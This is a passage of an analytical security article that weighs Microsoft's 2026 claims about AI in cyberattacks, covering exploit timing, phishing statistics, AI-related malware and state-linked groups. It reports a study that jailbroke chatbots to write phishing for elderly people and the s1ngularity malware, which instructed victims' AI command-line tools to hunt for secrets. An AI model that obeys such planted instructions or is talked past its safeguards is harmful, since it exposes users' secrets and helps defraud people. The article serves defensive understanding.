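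Data from Rapid7 and CrowdSec both support Microsoft's "single-digit days", with CrowdSec's median between two and seven days. Neither dataset can confirm the median of less than 24 hours for weaponization, because both measure attacks, and an exploit may exist for some time before attackers use it. Both also share Microsoft's selection problem, since they time only the flaws that attackers exploited.

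The best trend figure on whether attackers are getting faster comes from CrowdSec. Among the new flaws it tracks, the share that attackers exploited within 90 days rose from 8% in the last quarter of 2024 to 67% in the second quarter of 2026. The 90-day limit means every flaw is measured over the same amount of time. But CrowdSec chooses which flaws to track and may have become better at picking the ones attackers want. Its network also grew a lot in 2025, so it probably catches attacks that it would once have missed. Attackers have probably become faster, but I'd be surprised if the true change were close to eightfold.

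It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in only 8% of the threat reporting it tracked, and people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek, who runs its intelligence work, says company boards confuse a real explosion in AI-driven discovery with a rise in exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". The 8% is probably too low, because an attacker who uses a model to write an exploit leaves no sign of it on the victim's server. Still, Beek's view is consistent with the number of exploited Microsoft flaws, which has stayed flat.

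### Why a patch gives the flaw away

Attackers are fast in large part because "a patch is also a disclosure", as Microsoft's red team puts it. Fixing a flaw means changing the faulty part of the program, so anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them to see where to look for the flaw.

If the new version checks the length of an incoming message and the old one does not, the old version probably mishandles messages that are too long. The attacker then has to work out how a message from outside reaches that code and whether mishandling it does anything useful. The attacker can read the change directly in open-source software but has to compare binaries for proprietary software, where a single update may mix one security fix with hundreds of unrelated changes.

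People have searched patches for security fixes by hand for decades, but sorting through the changes used to take a skilled person a lot of time. A language model can read each change, explain what it does and pick out those that look like security fixes. It can also suggest how outside data reaches the changed code. Microsoft argues that AI makes this work faster and more reliable, so how quickly customers install a patch matters more than whether one exists.

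Models can also do the next step, writing the exploit. The Stack's *Defender under attack, HTTP/2 bomb and other record Patch Tuesday notes* cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview developed exploits for 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of them as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Many customers use those ratings to decide which patches can wait. Ratings based on how much a human exploit writer can do in limited time may be too optimistic if a model can do the same work with little effort, although 21 flaws is a small sample and developing an exploit in a laboratory is different from carrying out an attack.

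When defenders use AI to find a flaw that no attacker knew about, the patch may be the first hint attackers get. Customers who install it promptly are safer than before, but those who wait two months may be worse off. In its notes on the May 2026 updates, Microsoft (2026) wrote that its own staff had found a greater share of that month's flaws than before, many of them with AI, and that larger releases were becoming the norm. The number of exploited Microsoft flaws has stayed flat, which suggests that attackers have not yet made much use of what these patches reveal.

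### How long organizations take

According to DIGIT, Microsoft says organizations can take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems. Other data suggest it may take longer. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a study by the credit rating agency Moody's, which found a median time to patch of 87 days for flaws with known exploitation and 107 days for the rest. So organizations do prioritize the flaws that attackers use, but the median is only 20 days shorter.

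Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws from the previous two years, and warns that both attackers and defenders may have changed their pace since. Its figures also cover a broader set of flaws than Microsoft's range, which includes only critical flaws in exposed systems. This difference in scope could explain most of the gap.

Patching is slow partly because of laborious development processes and a lack of automated tests, according to WinFuture. A hospital also can't restart its patient records system whenever an update arrives, and an update that breaks the system can do as much damage in a day as an attacker. Microsoft expects the backlog of known but unpatched flaws to grow for several years.

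In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer lower-risk ones. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* says the three-day deadline applies if the system is exposed to the internet, the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, attackers can fully automate the exploit, and success gives them control of the system. Agencies have two weeks or two months to fix less dangerous flaws. CISA linked the order to AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Three days is ambitious compared with the median of 87 days, but it is still too slow for the 36% of flaws in CrowdSec's data that attackers used within a day.

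### Forty-four days of exposure

If attackers start to exploit a flaw on day 1 after disclosure and a company patches it on day 45, the middle of Microsoft's range, the company is exposed for 45 − 1 = 44 days. The table shows how the exposure changes if either side halves its time.

| Case | Exploitation begins | Company patches | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | day 1 | day 45 | 44 days |
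| Attackers halve their time | day 0.5 | day 45 | 44.5 days |
| Company halves its time | day 1 | day 22.5 | 21.5 days |

Attackers who already need only a day to exploit a flaw gain just half a day by working twice as fast, which adds about 1% to the exposure of a company this slow to patch. If the company patched twice as fast, it would cut its exposure by just over half.

The result would be different if attackers were slow to begin with. If they needed 30 days, the company would be exposed for 15 days, and halving the attackers' time would double that to 30. AI-driven weaponization may also do the most harm, in relative terms, to the organizations that patch fastest, because their speed used to protect them completely. An agency that meets CISA's three-day deadline has no exposure if exploitation starts on day 5, but two days of exposure if it starts on day 1.

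The risk from an unpatched flaw also varies from day to day. CrowdSec tracked attempts to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, after it became public in December 2025. In the first four days, it saw attempts from 887 internet addresses. From then until the end of May, it saw 308,473, with the busiest day about a week after publication. Attackers use many addresses briefly and then discard them, so these figures don't measure the number of attackers, but a company that patched within four days clearly avoided most of the attempts. However, CrowdSec considers the earliest attackers the most dangerous because they arrive before defenders have blocklists or ways to recognize the attack.

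A company can also reduce its exposure before it patches. To protect against Storm-1175, Microsoft recommends taking web-facing systems off the public internet where possible and putting the rest behind a firewall built for web traffic. Such measures are the main hope against zero-days, which have no patch yet. On its report page, Microsoft advises companies to report how much exposure they have removed instead of how many patches they have deployed, which is sensible given how few flaws attackers use.

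### Flaws from 2020 and earlier

Microsoft's detections show that many attackers target old flaws instead of new ones. Among detections linked to five leading CVEs, 58% involved a single flaw first disclosed in 2020, DIGIT reports. The percentage covers only those five flaws, and a detection may be an automated attempt that had no chance of working. But attackers would probably have stopped trying if nobody were still vulnerable.

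CrowdSec sees the same thing on other companies' servers. The 50 flaws it saw exploited most include some from 2002, 2012 and 2013, and 19 from 2021 and 2022. It detected scans from 88,428 IP addresses for a 2017 flaw in PHPUnit, a tool for testing web software that programmers sometimes leave on live servers by mistake.

A server that still has a 2020 flaw in 2026 has been exposed for around six years, so whether the first exploit took an hour or a month to write makes no practical difference. Attackers can reuse exploits that have circulated for years, so AI adds little here beyond making scanning easier. The owner may not know the server exists, and in that case installing each month's patches faster won't help until someone finds it.

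## AI-written phishing and other deception

Attackers don't need a software vulnerability if they can persuade an employee to let them in. Manipulating people instead of software is called social engineering, and phishing is its most common form. Attackers use most phishing emails to steal passwords. Microsoft's quarterly review *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that attempts to steal credentials made up 94–96% of email attacks with a malicious payload in each month of the second quarter of 2026. Conventional malware made up the rest.

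In voice phishing, the attacker deceives the target over a call. Microsoft (2026) explains that calling avoids the filters that scan messages and lets the attacker pressure the target in real time. Microsoft's *Help on the line* (2026) describes a November 2025 case in which an attacker posing as IT support called several employees of one company over Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling product. The attacker failed twice, but a third employee granted remote access to a company computer.

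In business email impersonation, the attacker poses as a boss, colleague or supplier and asks for money or information. The industry calls this business email compromise, although the attacker often imitates the sender without breaking into a real mailbox. The email may contain no link or attachment, which gives filters little to detect.

ClickFix is a newer trick in which a web page shows a fake error or a fake test to prove the visitor is human, then tells the visitor to resolve it by copying and running a command. The command installs the attacker's software. The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026) describes how attackers plant these lures on sites that people trust.

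| Method | What the victim meets | What the victim does |
|---|---|---|
| Email phishing | a message with a link or file | enters a password or opens the file |
| Voice phishing | a call, often from "IT support" | grants remote access or gives away a code |
| Business email impersonation | an email from a supposed boss or supplier | sends money or information |
| ClickFix | a web page with a fake problem | runs the attacker's command |

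Real attacks mix these methods. A phishing email can lead to a ClickFix page, and a caller can offer to help with suspicious emails that the attacker sent in the first place. The same break-in can therefore fit two or three categories, which makes the attacks hard to count.

### What AI changes

A language model can search the web for a target's employer, projects and colleagues, then write a message that mentions them. It can write fluently in languages such as Danish or Korean, so people can no longer rely on clumsy language to spot phishing. It can also impersonate an executive by copying their writing style, and keep up the correspondence once the victim replies. During calls, attackers can use cloned voices to sound like someone the victim knows. North Korean operatives use similar tools to pose as job applicants.

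AI probably adds least to ClickFix. The page needs only a few lines of text, which can be the same for every visitor, and the trick depends on people's habit of clicking through technical obstacles. A model can translate or vary the page, but a criminal with a template can do most of that too.

The largest effect may be on cost. Suppose one tailored message in a thousand earns an attacker $2,000, so the average message brings in $2. If a person paid $20 an hour needs half an hour to research and write each one, every message costs $10 and loses $8. If a model does the same work for 10 cents, every message makes $1.90. The attack therefore becomes profitable even if the AI-written message is only about as convincing as the human one.

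### Phishing's share of break-ins

Microsoft reports that attackers got in through phishing in 23% of incidents in 2026, up from 7% in 2025. Coker writes that generative AI is "likely partly" responsible. But social engineering's share roughly halved in the same data, so Microsoft must be using that term for deception it doesn't count as phishing, such as fake help-desk calls or ClickFix.

The figures for 2025 also changed between editions. Microsoft reported in the 2025 edition that 28% of breaches began with phishing or social engineering, but the two categories in the 2026 edition add up to only 22% for what should be the same twelve months.

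| Way in | 2025, as first published | 2025, in the 2026 edition | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | not separate | 7% | 23% |
| Social engineering | not separate | 15% | 7% |
| Both together | 28% | 22% | 30% |
| Web-facing software | 18% | 15% | 24% |

Microsoft may have reclassified old cases or drawn on a different set of incidents, and either would make the 7% an unreliable baseline. Deception as a whole rose from 22% to 30% on the new figures, much less than a tripling. Measured against the original 28%, it hardly rose at all. These totals assume that Microsoft files each incident under only one category, but the overlap would have to be large to support the headline tripling.

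Phishing gained 16 points while social engineering lost 8, so up to half of phishing's gain could have come from relabelling. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* says that ransomware operators were relying less on phishing and more on social engineering, often through help-desk calls and impersonation on Teams. A year later, the percentages moved sharply in the opposite direction. Criminals may have changed tactics again, but a simpler explanation would be that Microsoft had started counting fake help-desk calls on Teams as phishing.

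The percentages could also depend on the mix of victims. Virtualization Review points out that only large organizations can afford Microsoft's incident responders, so a few more cases from companies with the same kind of weakness can shift the figures.

Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion email phishing threats between April and June 2026, and the monthly number fell from 2.7 billion to 2.4 billion. These volumes don't show how much AI has affected phishing. Some types of phishing declined partly because in March Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out ready-made phishing tools. By June, phishing linked to the service was down 92% from its average in late 2025, and attacks that hid the phishing page behind a CAPTCHA (a test to check that a visitor is human) were down 81% from their March peak.

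No other service replaced Tycoon2FA at a similar scale during the quarter. If AI had made it easy for any criminal to build an equivalent, Tycoon2FA's customers should have recovered faster. But a phishing service also supplies hosting and ways around security checks, which a chatbot doesn't. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the third quarter reports a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of September, too late to be included in the annual report's data.

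### A million devices running ClickFix commands

DIGIT reports that between February and early May 2026, Microsoft's Defender software detected ClickFix commands running on more than 1.1 million devices, or roughly 12,000 a day. It also reports a roughly eightfold increase but gives no starting figure or date for the comparison.

This is better evidence of harm than a count of emails, because every one of these people fell for the trick. It still isn't a count of successful break-ins, because Defender may have stopped the command before it installed anything. It also counts a home computer the same as a bank's server.

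In a separate dataset from Defender Experts, a Microsoft service whose analysts watch customers' systems for intrusions, "user execution" accounted for 30% of initial access and valid accounts for another 20%. User execution means the victim ran something harmful, such as a file or a command, so it should include ClickFix. Valid accounts are real logins used by attackers, who may well have got the passwords through phishing.

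A year earlier, ClickFix alone made up 47% of the initial access that Defender Experts saw, according to The Hacker News. If ClickFix belongs to user execution in the newer data, its share was at most 30%, a fall of at least a third, even though the number of devices running its commands multiplied. Other kinds of attack may have grown even faster among the companies that pay for the service, or automatic defences may now stop most ClickFix attacks before an analyst has a case to investigate. The categories may also have changed. Quoting only the eightfold rise gives a misleading idea of how much ClickFix has displaced other methods of initial access.

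The 30% for user execution and the 23% for phishing describe different groups of cases, and one attack can appear in both, so they can't be added to conclude that deception causes over half of break-ins. If an employee follows a link in an email to a ClickFix page, the attack could appear as a phishing threat in the email data, a device in the Defender data, a case of user execution in the Defender Experts data and a phishing incident in the incident responders' data.

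### Fake bosses and fake help desks

Microsoft lists a yearly total of business email impersonation attacks among the key figures on its report page. Its quarterly reviews show that monthly counts vary widely. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and nearly 9 million in April alone, more than twice as many as in any earlier month. The count then dropped to 3.4 million in May and was 3.9 million in June. If monthly counts in the second half of 2025 were similar to those in May and June, the total for the reporting year was about 47 to 50 million.

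April's surge came from a small number of very large campaigns and was over by May. A chart that ended in April would have seemed to show the arrival of AI.

Microsoft describes a June 1 campaign in which a single attacker reached more than 67,000 people at more than 42,000 organizations in under three hours. The first batch of emails impersonated sales executives and asked for lists of unpaid customer invoices. The second impersonated chief executives and asked staff to send the executive's salary to a new bank account. The attacker's script filled in each executive's name, and an invisible image in each email revealed who had opened it. The attacker wrote to shared addresses, such as the payroll department's, to avoid having to research individual employees.

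Microsoft calls this a personalized operation on a scale "not practical to execute manually", but does not mention any use of AI. A mail-merge program can do this, so speed, volume and the right name at the bottom of an email are poor signs that a model was involved.

The quarterly review shows a steeper rise in voice phishing. Weekly malicious call attempts on Teams rose by about 80% in the first half of 2026 and ended June at nearly ten times their level in mid-2025. They must have grown faster before January, because an 80% rise is less than a doubling. Other companies also see phishing moving away from email. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that 42% of its phishing alerts in the first four months of 2026 came from workplace chat and collaboration tools, up from 30% in the previous four months.

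However, a growing share of voice phishing calls on Teams go unanswered, end quickly or are refused, which Microsoft attributes partly to its own protections. One of the key figures on Microsoft's report page is the share of voice phishing attacks that keep the victim on the line long enough for the manipulation to start. This is a more useful measure than the number of attempts, because attackers who made ten times as many calls but got a tenth as many conversations per call would have no more conversations than before.

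The call counts also don't show whether a person or a synthetic voice was speaking. Most calls come between 14:00 and 20:00 UTC on weekdays, roughly office hours on the US East Coast, and hardly any come at weekends. This pattern fits human callers with a working week, but it also fits AI callers, which would call when their targets are at their desks.

### Did AI write the message?

An email doesn't record whether a person or an AI wrote it, so investigators have to guess from its style, find the attacker's tools, or get records from the company whose model the attacker used.

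Writing style was a fair clue to whether a message was malicious when few criminals wrote polished English. Now honest employees also use AI to tidy up their emails, so AI-sounding prose doesn't mean a message is malicious, and an attacker can ask a model to write badly. In a campaign that reached more than 107,000 people in mid-June, Microsoft found an unfilled date placeholder in the name of an attached file. This is good evidence that a tool filled in a template for each recipient, but it doesn't show who wrote the template.

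Estimating how much of a large collection of emails is AI-written is easier than judging a single email. The email security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago published such an estimate in *Half the Spam in Your Inbox Is Generated by AI* (2025). They assumed that people had written nearly all the malicious emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails as a baseline for a detector. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing 51% of spam but only 14% of business email impersonation attacks.

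The low figure for impersonation makes sense given what these emails contain. In Microsoft's data for the second quarter of 2026, 87–92% of first messages were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?" Attackers don't need a model to write five words like that, and detectors can't tell whether a person or a model wrote them. AI would be more useful later in the exchange, when the victim asks about the new bank account, but a count of first messages would miss that use.

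Barracuda's team also found that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the others, but were no more urgent. Attackers seemed to be using AI to improve their wording and get past filters without changing the underlying pitch. The 51% figure is evidence that attackers have adopted AI, but finding out whether the better wording fooled more people requires sending both kinds of email and comparing the results.

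### Do more people click?

Microsoft wrote in its 2025 edition that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% for standard ones, a comparison that was widely repeated. It also wrote that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three numbers match an experiment on spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

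The experimenters recruited 101 people and divided them into four groups. The first group received generic phishing emails. Human experts researched the people in the second group and wrote them personalized emails. For the third group, an AI system searched the web for information about each person and wrote the email without help. For the fourth, the AI did the same, but a person could improve its work. The AI's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the people it looked up.

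| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (generic phishing) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

Microsoft's comparison leaves out the human experts, who did exactly as well as the AI. The gap between 12% and 54% therefore reflects the benefit of a personal message over a generic one, and isn't evidence that AI writes more persuasively than a skilled person. The AI matched the experts without using their time, and the estimate of 50 times the profit, which applies to large audiences, depends on that saving.

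The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so the true click rate for the AI's emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 70%. That is still clearly above 12%, but the experiment could have missed a 25-point difference between the AI and the experts in either direction. The participants were volunteers, and clicking a link doesn't necessarily give the attacker a password. Even a stolen password may be useless if the company uses phishing-resistant sign-in.

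Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees by sending them fake phishing emails, has run much larger tests on people at work. In a 2023 test with about 53,000 recipients, 2.9% clicked on emails written with ChatGPT and 4.2% clicked on emails written by people, so the AI did 31% worse. In *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025*, Hoxhunt reported that by March 2025 its newer AI agent did 24% better than its human specialists.

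This reversal is the best available sign that AI has become more persuasive and not just cheaper. The advantage is modest in absolute terms, though. At a 4% click rate, a 24% improvement means about one extra click per hundred emails. Such a result also helps Hoxhunt sell its training, and its agent had improved along with the models, so the test compares a whole system with a human team. Hoxhunt's far lower click rates are probably closer to what criminals get from office workers, who are busy, have email filters and have seen many test emails before.

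Heiding and Lermen (2025) studied a more vulnerable group in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* They got commercial chatbots to write phishing emails despite the chatbots' safety rules and sent a selection to 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that the emails can work, but not whether a human scammer would have done better.

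All these experiments used models that are now well over a year old, and today's models are probably at least as good at research and writing. In business email impersonation, at least, criminals had not abandoned generic emails by June 2026, which is surprising if tailored ones are now cheap and several times more effective. A generic first email may be enough to find the few people who will answer, and the attacker can then tailor later messages to them.

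## AI-written malware and the work attackers do after breaking in

When a phishing victim opens a file or runs a command, the attacker usually wants it to start malware. According to Coker, attackers frequently use AI to generate custom malware. People use the term "AI malware" loosely, for programs written with a model's help, programs that call a model while they run, and ordinary programs that take over AI tools on the victim's machine.

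### Three things called AI malware

Developers of AI-written malware use a model to write or debug some of the code, but the finished program is ordinary software that contains no AI. For example, several researchers have concluded that a model helped to write the ransomware FunkSec. Palo Alto Networks' *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes seven FunkSec variants, all from the first six days of January 2025. They switch off Windows' built-in antivirus, delete the backup copies that Windows keeps and replace the desktop wallpaper with a ransom note. Palo Alto Networks takes seven builds in six days as a further sign of AI help, but this is weak evidence because a programmer can change one line and produce a new build in minutes.

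Model-calling malware sends requests to an AI model during an attack and acts on the replies. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* analyses PROMPTSPY, an Android program that gives an attacker lasting access to a phone. PROMPTSPY sends one of Google's Gemini models a goal and a text description of what is on the screen. The model replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and its coordinates, and the malware imitates that gesture. Phones from different makers arrange their menus differently, so coordinates that work on one phone may miss the button on another, a problem the malware avoids by having the model read the screen each time. Google also describes HONESTCUE, which requests code from Gemini to hide from antivirus software that looks for known files.

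The s1ngularity malware used AI tools already installed on its victims' computers, so it did not need its own model. It spread in August 2025 through tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, so its victims were mostly programmers. Many programmers have AI command-line tools, which take typed instructions and can read files and run programs on the user's behalf. The malware instructed these tools to search for secrets, such as passwords and access keys. According to Microsoft, it leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. A programmer's access key can open a whole company's code or cloud systems, so the damage could have spread well beyond those 225.

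When an attacker hijacks an installed tool, the victim pays for the model, the tool may already have permission to read the relevant files, and the malware can carry a short instruction instead of a search program that antivirus software might recognize. But this works only on machines that have such a tool, and the model may refuse. Microsoft's totals cover the malware as a whole, so they don't show how many of the secrets an ordinary file search would have missed.

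| Kind of malware | Whose model | When the attacker uses it | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | the developer's | before the attack | FunkSec |
| Model-calling | an outside service's | during the attack | PROMPTSPY |
| Tool-hijacking | the victim's | during the attack | s1ngularity |

### How much of it reaches victims

Palo Alto Networks collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them (3%) in data from its customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, samples companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name in the filename. One ransomware demonstration listed a Bitcoin payment address from which nobody can recover money.

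Even some of the 12 are doubtful. FunkSec accounts for seven or eight of them (the text and the list of files give different counts). Another is a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organizations, and one made the list only because attackers delivered it alongside AI-themed bait. Palo Alto Networks doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running.

The study appeared in August 2026, but its customer data ends in June 2025, before s1ngularity and before Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers were using model-calling malware in real operations. For estimating how much malware AI writes, the selection of samples is a bigger problem than the age of the data. Researchers can only collect samples that they recognize as AI-related, and a competent developer who tidies up a model's code leaves little to recognize. The 3% is the share of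 known AI-related samples that reached customers, so it could stay small even if models wrote most new malware.

Microsoft's daily count of new malware files rose by only about 4% in a year, which is a little surprising if AI has made custom malware easy to make. However, criminals have long had tools that repackage one program into thousands of different-looking files, so the number of files was never a good measure of how much work they put in. AI might improve the programs without increasing the count.

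### What state-linked groups do with AI

Microsoft also reports that groups linked to governments use AI. According to WinFuture's summary of the findings, Chinese groups use AI to search for vulnerabilities. Russian groups use AI-generated tools and "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and lets a model write it. North Korean groups use AI for false identities, social engineering and malware, and to manage the servers and websites from which they run attacks.

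Microsoft would have the most trouble observing the Chinese groups' search for vulnerabilities. An attacker can do this work on their own computer, before any victim's system has recorded anything, so Microsoft's telemetry would miss it, but the company that runs the model can see the requests. Microsoft has had some access to this kind of evidence through OpenAI since at least February 2024, when the two companies published joint findings alongside Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) also credits work with OpenAI for finding that Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, used models to research a known flaw in a Windows support tool.

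Google's records of how people use Gemini support the claim about China. A group with suspected links to China told the model to act as a security expert and examine the software in TP-Link routers. Other attackers tried an add-on for Anthropic's Claude that supplies lessons from more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, which a Chinese website collected between 2010 and 2016. Anthropic also blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the espionage campaign it uncovered in late 2025. Groups outside China search for flaws too. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities (CVEs) and check exploits. Such records show what a group tried to do, but the group may have found nothing useful.

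For the Russian groups, the evidence of AI use is in the malware itself, which Microsoft can collect from its customers' machines. Google found two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in attacks on Ukrainian organizations, and it links those attacks to Russia. Both contain a lot of harmless code that hides the harmful part. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, which serves only as padding. CANFAIL has comments that label certain blocks of code as unused. Someone who wrote decoy code by hand would be unlikely to label it, so the attackers probably pasted in a model's output without reading it. This evidence is convincing for these two programs, but the same approach would identify AI use only by careless developers.

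Microsoft's case against the North Korean groups is the strongest because it has several kinds of evidence. North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false names, an operation Microsoft tracks as Jasper Sleet. In its June 2025 account of the scheme, Microsoft said it had suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts the workers had created. It has also compared their applications and found the same AI-generated photo, slightly altered, on résumés for different people. The workers use voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews. Once hired, they use AI to answer colleagues' messages and write code they couldn't write alone.

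Another North Korean group, Coral Sleet, left signs of AI help in a program called OtterCookie. Its code marks successes and failures with green ticks and red crosses, and has chatty comments such as "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed". A human programmer might do either, but together they're fairly good evidence of AI help. Coral Sleet has also used AI agents to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malware.

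Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) ranks North Korean groups on a four-stage scale. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet and Jade Sleet are at the top stage, where a group uses AI throughout its work. In one week of June 2026, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three fake companies, each with its own websites and social media profiles. Microsoft infers AI use from the speed and breadth of this campaign. It also infers that Onyx Sleet used AI to make more than 100 phishing PDFs, because their timestamps show that the group made dozens at a time within minutes.

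The timestamps are weaker evidence than Microsoft suggests, because a script that fills in a template can also produce dozens of PDFs in minutes. The text of the PDFs would be better evidence if each contained details that a template couldn't supply. Microsoft says the files had target-specific details but, according to IntelFusions, relies on the timing. Microsoft also judges that people still direct all these North Korean operations, which fits the rest of the evidence.

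### From days to minutes

In its most dramatic claim about speed, Microsoft says AI has cut the time attackers need to find credentials, move between machines and extract data from days to minutes. There is good reason to expect a large gain, because an intruder on an unfamiliar network has a lot to read, including lists of machines and accounts, settings, logs and thousands of documents. A person reads these slowly and may not know the systems or even the language.

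In *AI as tradecraft*, Microsoft explains how attackers use models for this work:

| Task | What a model does | What can still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding credentials | helps search files and databases for passwords and keys | getting permission to read them |
| Moving between machines | compares accounts and permissions, suggests a route, explains errors | waiting for a useful account to appear |
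| Extracting data | turns a goal into a database query, summarizes files, picks the most valuable | copying the data |

The first two columns follow Microsoft's account, while the last lists common obstacles that reading faster doesn't remove. An intruder may also go slowly on purpose, because copying a whole database at midday can set off an alarm. In March 2026, Microsoft wrote that AI sped up attackers' decisions and troubleshooting when they moved between machines but didn't automate the movement.

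Better selection can make even the copying faster. At 100 megabits a second, an intruder needs about 22 hours to copy out a terabyte (8 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 80,000 seconds). If a model picks out the 10 gigabytes that matter before copying starts, the copying takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A fall from about a day to minutes is therefore plausible for some thefts, though an attacker who already knew which folder to take would gain almost nothing.

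Criminals already sell this ability to read quickly. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and Email* (2026) reports that a Microsoft executive described a paid service at an October 2026 conference that analyses email inboxes and is tied to more than 10,000 organizations. A fraudster impersonating a supplier needs to know who pays whom and when, and a model can work this out from years of emails much faster than a person can.

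These gains are plausible, but Microsoft's opening statement gives no starting time, finishing time or number of cases for "days to minutes". Neither do its ten takeaways or the accounts by Coker and WinFuture. WinFuture says AI can shorten the tasks to minutes, which could be true even if only a handful of attacks were that fast. The "days to seconds" in Microsoft's companion article is just as vague, since seconds would make sense for summarizing a log file but not for a whole theft. Readers can't check either phrase without knowing what Microsoft timed.

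Other companies have published numbers that show smaller gains. Palo Alto Networks analysed more than 750 incidents in 50 countries, and its *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (Milburn, 2026) reports that the time to extract data fell from five hours to about 72 minutes. CyberScoop describes a single case in which an attacker used an AI agent framework to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses in less than 10 hours. An executive at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 estimated that this would have taken at least 10 days before AI.

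| Evidence | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 750 incidents (Milburn) | 5 hours | 72 minutes | about 4 times |
| One intrusion (CyberScoop) | 10 days, estimated | under 10 hours | at least 24 times |
| Microsoft's phrase, read as 2 days to 20 minutes | 2 days | 20 minutes | 144 times |

The comparison of incidents is the most informative because it uses real attacks from both before and after the recent change. It suggests that many thieves already took hours rather than days before the change, so they had less time to save than Microsoft's phrase implies. But if the figures describe only the fastest attacks, the typical one could still have taken days. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Attackers may have got faster because they had better ordinary scripts or stole more powerful accounts, and AI is only a possible contributor according to the summary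 of the findings.

The 10-day estimate comes from an expert, but nobody ran the same attack without AI. The speed-up also depends on how many hours a day people would work. Ten days around the clock is 240 hours, while ten eight-hour days is 80, which would cut the speed-up to about 8 times. Some of the time saved may come from software running without breaks.

State-linked groups using an AI attack tool called ARTEX have sometimes gained privileged access within minutes, according to *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026). Storm-1175, by contrast, often took five or six days to get from break-in to ransomware, and Microsoft lists no AI among the group's tools. "Days to minutes" therefore probably describes some tasks in some attacks, but not the typical intrusion.

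Microsoft could build a proper baseline from its incident responders' timelines. For each year, it could publish the median time from entry to the first use of a stolen account and to the first copying of data, and compare intrusions that show signs of AI with those that don't. This would be far more informative than a slogan, though still imperfect, because skilled groups may be both faster and more likely to use AI.

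### Are any of the methods new?

Microsoft's researchers say attackers are using AI to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale. Palo Alto Networks agrees that the underlying techniques have hardly changed. It argues that how to break into a system depends on that system's technology, whatever tools the attacker uses. Google, by contrast, wrote in November 2025 of "novel AI-enabled malware" and a new phase of abuse.

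AI-written malware fits Microsoft's view best. FunkSec disables antivirus software and deletes backups, as other ransomware did long before language models. The decoy code in LONGSTREAM is an old trick too, and AI only makes it easier to write pages of it. Palo Alto Networks reports that its usual methods caught every sample directed at a customer, because they detect what a program does, regardless of who wrote it. That reasoning is sound, although the company sells those methods and can't count malware that it missed.

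The picture is more mixed for malware that calls an AI model. Malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection has existed since about 1990, and thieves controlled victims' phones remotely before PROMPTSPY. The difference now is that some of the instructions don't exist until the model replies, so an analyst who takes the file apart can find the prompt but can't list everything the program might do. But such malware needs an internet connection and a working account with an AI company, and the company can close that account. Google says it has disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY, although the operators had built in a way to replace the account key. In March 2026 Microsoft still called attackers' efforts in this area "experimental and uneven".

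The s1ngularity attack is the strongest example of a new method. Attackers have long used administrative tools already on a victim's machine, a practice known as living off the land. But those tools do only what their commands specify, so the attacker has to know where to look. An AI tool can take a general request in plain language, work out where secrets are likely to be and search there with the user's own permissions. Attackers stole secrets before, but they couldn't do it this way until people installed such tools. Microsoft's cheat sheet lists s1ngularity among attacks on AI systems, so the company may not have meant its statement about familiar methods to cover it.

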